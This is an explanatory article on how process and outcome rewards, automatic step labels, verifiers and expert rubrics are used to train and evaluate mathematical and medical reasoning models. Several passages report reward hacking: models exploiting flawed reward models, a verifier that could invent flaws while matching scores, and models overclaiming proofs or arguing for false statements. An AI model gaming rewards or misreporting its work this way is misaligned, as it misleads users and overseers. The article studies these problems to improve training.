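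DeepSeek left PRMs out of R1's training because steps were hard to define and label, and because the model could learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes (reward hacking). Automatic labels could be poor, and people could not label enough steps. Retraining the PRM to prevent reward hacking would take more computation and complicate training. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs were useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, but judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

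R1's results show that a model can do very well on problems with checkable answers without feedback on its steps, but not whether good step feedback would have improved it further. The best results for progress-based rewards come from models much smaller than R1, and DeepSeek's objections about the extra computation become more serious as training grows.

The choice also depends on what the user needs. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate the result, and process feedback otherwise. A program that checks answers may be complete enough for someone who needs only a number, but not for a student who wants to learn from the working, because the program would accept the solution to the face mask problem.

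## Can the marking of steps be automated?

In mathematics, developers can now automate most of the marking used in training. A program can mark a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times, or by prompting another model to judge the step. If the solution is in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every inference. But the first two methods make more mistakes on harder problems, and developers need people to mark steps to find out how many mistakes these methods make.

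### Marking a step by what follows it

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they gave the problem and the solution up to and including that step to a model called the *completer*, which finished the solution eight times. A program then compared the eight answers with the answer key.

Suppose six of the eight are right. The *soft label* is the share that succeeded, 6/8 = 0.75. The *hard label* is 1, because one success is enough. If all eight fail, both labels are 0. The researchers trained their PRM on hard labels, which were simpler to use and worked about as well.

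The method produced about 440,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, it got 44.5% of MATH problems right, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. The researchers also used the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it was trained on ORM scores. This gain is a modest exception to the later claim by Setlur and colleagues that nobody had made such rewards work.

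The labels measure the chance of success, which can differ from correctness in two ways:

- **A wrong step from which the model recovers.** In the cafeteria problem, suppose a step says that 23 − 20 = 4. If one completion in eight ignores this line, starts again from 23 apples and answers 9, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1.
- **A right step that the model cannot finish.** A correct first step in an olympiad problem leaves most of the work to do. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95^8 = 0.66, so the step gets a label of 0 about two times out of three.

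More completions reduce the second problem but make the first one worse. With 64 completions from the correct step, at least one succeeds 96% of the time, so the step nearly always gets a hard label of 1. A wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time gets that label just as often. No number of completions can separate the two steps, because a completion is equally likely to succeed from either.

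Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four completions per step by a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more completions, probably because more wrong steps led to a right answer by luck. Accuracy may also be lower across the full dataset, because the researchers labelled it with a much smaller model and most of its solutions were to the harder MATH problems.

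### Finding the first mistake with fewer completions

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computation. If solutions average six steps, 440,000 of them need about 21 million completions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It uses binary search to find the first mistake, which is all that a PRM like the one trained on PRM800K needs. For an eight-step solution with a wrong answer, the search might go as follows:

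1. The completer continues from step 4, and some attempts succeed. The mistake must come later.
2. It continues from step 6, and some attempts succeed again. The mistake must be in step 7 or 8.
3. It continues from step 7, and every attempt fails. Step 7 is the first mistake.

The search tests three positions instead of eight. With *k* completions at each position, a solution of *M* steps needs about *k* log₂ *M* completions instead of *kM*. For 64 steps, the search tests 6 positions instead of 64. However, the method assumes that the result at each position is right. If the completer fails to finish a correct first half, the search looks for the mistake there and never examines the second half.

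The algorithm also stores its completions in a tree and searches them for further mistakes. It favours completions that reach a wrong answer from a point where the model usually succeeds, much as Lightman and colleagues selected convincing solutions with wrong answers. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels without human annotators. They raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on MATH from 51% to 69.4% by combining their PRM with a weighted form of majority voting, though some of that gain comes from the voting.

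### Testing whether a PRM finds mistakes

A PRM can be good at choosing right answers without being good at finding wrong steps, so testing whether it finds them requires steps that people have marked. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench for this purpose. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve openly available models: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models started a new step after every line and others wrote long paragraphs, so a language model first divided the solutions into steps of more similar size. Experts then marked the first mistake in each solution. Mistakes include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, and missing conditions or justifications.

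A model taking the test must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. A PRM trained on PRM800K found the first mistake in 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 86.3% of the sound ones. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3, well below the ordinary average of 58.

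*PRMBench* (2025) tests for more specific faults under three headings: simplicity (such as redundant steps), soundness (such as wrong or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (such as missing conditions). According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model inserted the faults and people then verified them. Inserting faults lets the researchers control the type of fault, but these faults may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

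### How the sources of labels compare

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They are part of Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench. The model judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to check each step. The last column shows average accuracy over seven other benchmarks when each process reward model (PRM) chose the best of eight solutions.

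| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of all four parts | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuation (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

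The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, even though it had the fewest training examples. Continuation worked well on GSM8K but poorly on olympiad problems, where it is harder to reach the right answer from a correct step and more wrong steps lead to right answers. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was too lenient. It accepted over 95% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had no mistakes but found the first mistake in only 22.3% of the others.

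The last column gives almost the opposite ranking for the Qwen data and PRM800K. Continuation labels did best, although none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Choosing among solutions tests only the final answer, so a PRM gains nothing by rejecting a right answer that rests on a wrong step, and developers who use only this test can miss a PRM's failure to spot such steps. Zhang and colleagues looked at these cases in ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data identified the faulty step in an average of 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

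A continuation score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores for successive steps counts the same risk several times. For PRMs trained on these scores, the last step's score worked better than the product or minimum of all the step scores, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge.

To improve the automatic labels, the Qwen researchers kept a solution only if continuation and the model judge located the first mistake in the same place. This *consensus filtering* discards a solution if, for example, the completer recovers from a wrong step but the judge rejects that step, or the completer cannot finish after a right step but the judge accepts it. The filtering removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM found mistakes much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and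 about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. It cannot remove labelling mistakes that both methods make, and it may discard many of the hardest solutions.

With this filter, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the automatic labels are more accurate, because the team generated solutions to about half a million problems, while PRM800K covers 12,000, all from MATH. The result does show that larger and more varied data can make up for imperfect labels.

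*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes step labels as particularly important for finding mistakes. It reports that a process reward model (PRM) trained on pseudo-labels scored very low, while a Qwen PRM with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result. Models supplied those additional labels, so the comparison suggests that detailed step labels help, but not that people need to write them.

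### Models that explain their verdicts

A model can also check solutions without being specially trained to do so. On ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored 61.9 when prompted to act as a judge. The small reasoning model o1-mini, from 2024, scored 87.9, higher than any of the specialised PRMs described here. Judging a difficult step requires reasoning, so a model that can work through it has an advantage.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes *generative* PRMs, such as GenPRM and ThinkPRM, which write a critique of a step before giving a verdict. The software can then turn the verdict into a score by dividing the model's probability of "yes" by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A reader can also check the critique.

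A PRM that judges each step before reading the next can misjudge an odd-looking step that later proves useful. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their PRM the rest of the solution and its own judgments of earlier steps. In one test, access to later steps cut the share of mistakes that the PRM placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Using this method to guide a search takes more computation, because the software must finish a solution before the PRM can judge the next step.

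The larger version of GPRM, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. Its PRMBench score was the highest in the comparison, 4.3 points above a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model. On ProcessBench, it scored only 1.5 points higher than GenPRM, and lower than both o1-mini and the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 78.3. The comparison leaves out the leading general models of 2025 and 2026, so higher scores may now be possible. GPRM also learned partly from difficult examples in PRM800K, so it still depended on human marks.

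A judge that reads a solution once can follow a plausible mistake to the same wrong conclusion. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a solution forwards, testing whether each step follows from the one before, and backwards, starting with the answer and checking whether the solution meets every condition of the problem. In both directions, it can run Python code instead of relying on its own arithmetic. When this judge chose among 128 solutions, it gave the right answer to 79.0% of MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a similar Qwen model without the added training. The training rewarded verdicts on whole solutions, so this result is little evidence of how well the judge finds the exact step that is wrong.

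### Step rewards from answer labels

Developers can also obtain step scores without labelling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains an outcome reward model of a special form. The reward for a solution is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and a fixed reference model give it. These are products of token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

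reward = Σ log [P(token | trained model) / P(token | reference model)].

A step's reward is the sum of its terms. Suppose one step contains a token that the trained model considers twice as likely as the reference model does, and the next contains a token that it considers a quarter as likely. If the models agree on all other tokens, the two steps receive log 2 = +0.69 and log ¼ = −1.39, and the solution receives their sum, −0.69. Training uses only whether the final answer is right, but the formula assigns part of the reward to every step. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve the result.

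PRIME uses these implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME combines them with the reward for the answer and updates the reward model on each new batch of solutions, again using only answer labels. The updates keep the reward model suited to the model it scores as that model changes, which matters because adding up step rewards can make an imperfect PRM's errors larger and easier to exploit.

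Implicit rewards require no step labels, but they don't find mistakes reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs based on this method, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, similar to Math-Shepherd's own PRM. A large ORM scored 38.9. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model can learn something about steps from answers alone, but on hard problems it learns much less than it can from step labels.

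### Labels without an answer key

Continuation and implicit rewards both require known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key with repeated checking. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked every solution 16 times, for about a million checks in total. The majority verdict on each step became its label.

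A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check. It also did slightly better than a PRM whose labels came from a judge with access to the right answer, which scored 66.4. The researchers found that knowing the answer tended to lead the judge to accept faulty steps in solutions with right answers and reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

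Majority voting removes the judge's occasional mistakes but not its repeated ones. Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. A single check matched their marks 76% of the time, and the majority vote of 16 checks matched them 89% of the time. If each check had a 76% chance of being right and the checks were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The 89% figure suggests that the checks often make the same mistake, although some of the researchers' own marks may also be wrong.

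The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using their PRMs' final verdict on each solution as the reward. Training with a PRM that explained its verdicts raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with the answer key. Training with a PRM that gave verdicts without explanations resulted in 44.1%, although that PRM had been slightly better at finding mistakes on ProcessBench. Random rewards brought no improvement.

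This does not mean that answer keys are less accurate than process reward models (PRMs). The labels came from a larger, newer model, so the PRMs may have passed on some of its ability. Two of the six benchmarks contain only 30 problems each, and the better PRM led by a single problem on each. The researchers also had to deal with reward hacking.

### Proofs that a program can check

Checking a formal proof does not require a judge's opinion. In a language such as Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program checks whether every inference follows from the rules of logic. If any step is invalid, the program rejects the proof and shows where the problem is. The check needs no answer key, and fluent writing does not affect the result. Formal tools can also label steps for ordinary PRMs. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FOVER, which uses two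 such tools, Z3 and Isabelle, to mark mistakes in training data.

But the checker only confirms that the proof matches the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, the natural numbers in Lean include 0 but no negative numbers, and Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. The claim that *n* − 1 is less than *n* is therefore false for *n* = 0, though it looks obvious. A translation can also make a problem too easy by leaving out a condition or adding an assumption. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything.

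In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. For training, a language model translated a large collection of problems written in ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. A bad translation does limited harm in training, because the resulting statement can still be useful practice, but it matters much more when people want the answer to the original problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six.

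Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, applied Lean to logic puzzles in ordinary language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a claim is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument for each possibility, with Lean proofs for "true" and "false". Training then rewards each part separately:

advantage of a token = advantage of the whole response + λ × advantage of the argument that contains it,

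where λ sets the weight of the separate rewards. A valid proof can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong, which ordinary GRPO does not allow. When the trained model answers a new puzzle, it can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times. Accuracy was 1.8 to 6.4 points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the base model.

Lean checks only part of this process. It cannot confirm an "unknown" answer, because the model gives no proof that the facts are insufficient. It also works from a translation of the puzzle. For example, a puzzle might say that birds can fly, that penguins are birds that cannot fly, and that Tux is a penguin. A reader will treat penguins as an exception, but a literal translation contradicts itself, so Lean would accept proofs both that Tux can fly and that he cannot.

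Most mathematical writing is not in Lean, and some developers instead train models to judge proofs in ordinary language, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2.

### What people still need to mark

Developers no longer need people to mark hundreds of thousands of steps to train a competitive PRM for mathematics. Human marks are harder to replace when testing a PRM. Without the experts' marks in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's own continuation labels would have looked like the best of the four the team compared. A model cannot replace the experts in such a test, because any mistakes it shared with the PRM would count as correct verdicts.

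People can also mark the cases that automatic methods handle badly. ActPRM, a system in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, requests a human label only when the automatic signals are uncertain. This saves work but misses confident mistakes, such as a step that all 16 checks wrongly accept. To find those, people must also mark some randomly chosen steps.

Someone has to check a formal proof's statement against the original problem, but does not have to read the proof. Continuation and implicit rewards still need reliable answer keys, which people usually provide. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and reward hacking as it relies less on independent evidence. That risk is greatest in work with no answer key or formal checker, where the available evidence may be an expert's opinion.

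## How is expert judgement used where there is no answer key?

Experts mark a sample of the work, or write criteria for marking it, and a model then applies their standard to work that experts don't have time to read. Developers have made good progress with this on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. It is harder in medicine and law, where competent experts can disagree and a sensible decision can still turn out badly.

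### Marking written proofs

A proof problem often states its conclusion in advance. If the task is to prove that a certain number exists, every attempt will end by saying that it exists, so a grader can't judge an attempt by its last line. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person has to read a proof written in ordinary language.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems worth seven points each. Each model attempted every problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. The USAMO publishes no standard solutions, so the researchers wrote a marking scheme for each problem from solutions they found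 online and checked. Two graders marked each solution independently and gave partial credit for significant progress.

The best model scored 30%, and seven of the eleven scored less than 5%. The researchers also asked models to grade the proofs, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table shows some of the average scores out of 42.

| Author of the proofs | Experts' marks | o4-mini's marks | o3-mini's marks |
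|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave most models close to 20 points and overrated its own proofs about 22-fold. Marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but they favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. The experts' marks also have a weakness, because the researchers added the four highest-scoring models after the first round of grading, so those proofs were not fully anonymous.

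Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also called important steps trivial without proving them, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem; two attempts by o3 were exceptions.

One mistake may have come from training on final answers. A problem asked for all positive integers *k* that satisfy a condition. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number does, but then boxed only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute such behaviour to reinforcement learning that bases the reward on a boxed answer. They did not test this explanation by training a model in another way.

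### Proof scores in 2026

These results are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. It puts the best 2025 score at just under 5%, counting only models released before that contest. Petrov and colleagues include Gemini 2.5 Pro among those models, which would raise the 2025 figure to about 25%.

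Model graders have also improved. For the 2026 contest, a jury of three models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution.

| Author of the proofs | After human review | GPT-5.4's marks | Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks | Claude Opus 4.6's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

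All three graders did well on GPT-5.4's proofs, which contained few mistakes. Gemini and Claude gave the weaker proofs, including their own, marks that were too high. The comparison may slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because people reviewed solutions that the jury had already marked instead of marking them independently.

A model that scores well on a contest can still fail to recognise when it has no proof. MathArena also alters results from recent research papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. Someone who asks for a proof of a false conjecture may therefore get a convincing argument for it.

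Scores also depend on who marks the answers. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a model by the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) had scored 42 out of 42. *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, in The Standard, reported that Huawei also claimed a perfect score and that both companies announced their own results. RedNote's statement referred to the IMO's official judging process.

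Official marking at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) combines expert judgement with a prepared scheme and discussion. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that each problem has a marking scheme, ready before the exam, that lists the marks for typical kinds of progress. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the people who assign the marks also consult team leaders and each other to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator describes company representatives with laptops asking for marks on the spot at a closing party, which skipped those discussions.

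Research problems are harder to mark because there is no marking scheme for an unpublished proof. The First Proof project gives models questions from mathematicians' own research. In its first round, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second round, in June 2026, mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing who had written them. They used four grades like those of a journal, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026): essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right.

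### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for turning a limited number of expert marks into a training signal for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mainly from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of them:

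- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- **0** for a fatal error or critical gap

The paper does not give the number of proofs that the experts scored, so the amount of expert work is unknown.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a *verifier*, a model that reads a proof, describes its flaws and predicts the expert's score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, the reward is

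*R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

*R*_format is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a proof that the expert scored 0 receives a reward of 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. The experts scored whole proofs, and the reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could predict the right score while inventing the flaws. To close the loophole, experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, judging whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. DeepSeek trained a *meta-verifier* to predict these marks and multiplied the reward by its score:

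*R*_verifier = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta.

If the verifier correctly gives a proof a score of 0 but criticises only valid steps, *R*_meta should now bring the reward down to 0. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from experts would be.

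### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The next step was to train a model to write proofs. DeepSeek had found that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one response tended to call it correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It therefore rewarded the writer for both parts:

*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 × *R*_proof + 0.24 × *R*_self).

*R*_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_self is *R*_score × *R*_meta, where *R*_score now compares the writer's own score with the verifier's, and *R*_meta measures the quality of the writer's analysis. The table shows the highest reward the writer can get in each case, when *R*_format and *R*_meta are both 1.

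| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer with a hopeless proof gains 0.24 in reward by admitting it. The best strategy is still to find and repair the flaws before answering, which can raise the reward to 1.

Suppose a proof has a probability *q* of getting a 1 from the verifier and otherwise gets a 0. Under the formula, claiming a perfect score earns the writer an average of *q*, while admitting failure earns 0.76*q* + 0.24(1 − *q*). Claiming a perfect score therefore earns more whenever *q* is above 0.5. This includes a proof with a 60% chance of getting a 1, although a mathematician who wanted to rely on the result would probably want better odds.

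### Replacing the experts' marks with repeated checks

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek first helped the experts by showing them flaws that the verifier had reported, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. It then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real, and a majority of these checks decides.
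3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, it gets a 1.
4. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking completely. DeepSeek reports good agreement with experts in quality checks but gives no figure.

The procedure gives a minority of critical analyses more weight than a simple vote would. If each of eight independent checks has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw, at least one finds it 83% of the time, but a majority finds it only about 1% of the time. But false alarms also add up. If each check has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, at least one of the eight rejects it 34% of the time. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms.

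Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested rejecting a proof after a single objection, using human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Majority voting hardly helped, but this pessimistic rule worked better as they added checks. In their most efficient version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops if it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

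Some of those apparent false alarms were correct, and the human graders had made the mistake. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where a model had rejected a proof that human graders gave full marks. In eight of ten cases for Gemini 3 Pro, and nine of twenty for GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the graders missed. A weaker Qwen model found a critical error in only one of twenty cases, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. The researchers classified these cases themselves and had an interest in showing that their method worked. Even so, a strong verifier may now be more accurate than some of the expert labels developers use to test it.

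### How well the trained model did

For its hardest tests, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs of each problem and had the model check each proof 64 times. The model then revised the best proofs using the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Contest | Problems solved completely | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
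| Putnam 2024 (university students) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model's IMO and CMO scores were high enough for gold medals, and its 118 points out of 120 on the Putnam exceeded the highest human score of 90. "Mathematical experts" marked the proofs, but the paper does not name them, mention official marking, or describe in detail how the contests were marked.

Later evidence is more independent. MathArena ran another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, with the proof-search procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2 and submitted its solutions to the 2025 Putnam. The official jury knew that a model had written them and gave them 86%, which would have placed the model among the top three human participants. The result supports the method as a whole, but does not show how much the experts' marks contributed and how much the large amount of computation did.

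DeepSeek's approach falls between process and outcome supervision. The experts read every line of a proof, but the training signal was one number for the whole proof. Although no one marked the individual steps, the verifier learned to point out particular flaws, with help from experts who judged its criticisms.

### Turning experts' criteria into rewards

A marking scheme for an olympiad problem is a kind of rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response. Rubrics can also cover questions for which no proof or single right answer exists. To use one in training, developers have a model judge whether a response meets each criterion, then combine the verdicts:

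reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and the response is graded on three criteria: it tells the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), mentions a heart attack as a possible cause (weight 3), and uses plain language (weight 1). A response that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 1)/9 = 0.67. One that meets the second and third scores (3 + 1)/9 = 0.44. Reinforcement learning can use these scores in the same way as the result of an answer check.

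For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for judging a model's final reply in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out several good ones. A grading model applies the criteria, and OpenAI compared a sample of its verdicts with those of physicians. HealthBench is a test, but developers can also base training rewards on criteria like these.

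In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) have a model write the rubric as well. The model receives a question and a reference answer, and sorts its criteria into four groups. *Essential* criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. *Important* criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, *optional* ones cover style or extra depth, and *pitfalls* cover common mistakes. In medicine, a model trained with the best version of the method scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's overall rating of each response.

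This makes rubrics much cheaper, but if a physician writes the reference answer instead of the rubric, the rubric reflects their judgement only indirectly. The prompt for writing rubrics includes a warning that the reference answer may be incomplete. A response gets no reward for a point that is missing from both the reference answer and the model's criteria, however important that point is to the patient.

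### Rubrics for the answer and rubrics for the reasoning

HealthBench's criteria cover only the reply the user sees, but rubrics can also cover the reasoning behind it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. It also cites a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

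Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, used a model's failures to build rubrics for judging reasoning. They collected solutions to 450 to 800 problems each in software, mathematics and chemical engineering. A language model first shortened each chain of thought to the steps that had influenced the answer, so that an abandoned idea would not count as an error. It then compared the wrong solutions with the right answers and listed what had gone wrong, which produced about 250 possible errors per field.

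To judge a new solution, a model selects the kinds of error that might be relevant, then checks the reasoning for them. If it finds any, it counts the whole solution as wrong. This improved the detection of wrong solutions by up to 11.6%. In reinforcement learning with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the rubrics led to up to 45% higher accuracy than using a general model judge. The results came close to those of training with answer checks, but the training needed less than 20% as many known answers.

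No expert wrote these rubrics, and the main tests used problems whose answers the researchers could check. The study therefore suggests that a detailed list of errors helps a judge, but it doesn't show that the method works where nobody can say which answers are wrong.

Med-PRM, a process reward model from 2025, scores each step of a medical solution using passages from clinical guidelines and research. A language model created the training labels by comparing the steps with the retrieved passages. This partly replaces a physician's judgement with written medical knowledge, although the model still has to decide whether a passage applies to the patient. The researchers tested Med-PRM on five sets of medical questions and two open-ended diagnostic tasks, and reported improvements of up to 13.5% over the base models. Combined with another medical model, it scored over 80% on MedQA, a set of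 exam questions for doctors, using models of 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What the judge examines | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | The final reply | The whole reply |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | The response, which may include reasoning | The whole response |
| Weir and colleagues | A shortened version of the reasoning | The whole solution |
| Med-PRM | Each step, with medical sources | Each step |

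Experts can also write rubrics that reward progress during a task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for training agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Such rewards are called *dense* because they give feedback more often than a single score at the end.

### What carries over from mathematics

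Other fields can also use a small amount of expert judgement to train or guide a model judge. DeepSeek's second check may be useful there, since a model judging medical or legal advice can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. But DeepSeek's experts could compare a claimed flaw with the proof itself, whereas other professions often have no standard as firm.

Two doctors with the same facts may disagree about whether a patient needs a scan because they give different weight to the small risk of missing a disease and the harm of unnecessary treatment. If one of them writes the rubric, training rewards the model for following that doctor's preference. Developers can keep only the criteria that several experts support, but the rubric may then be of little use on the questions where advice matters most.

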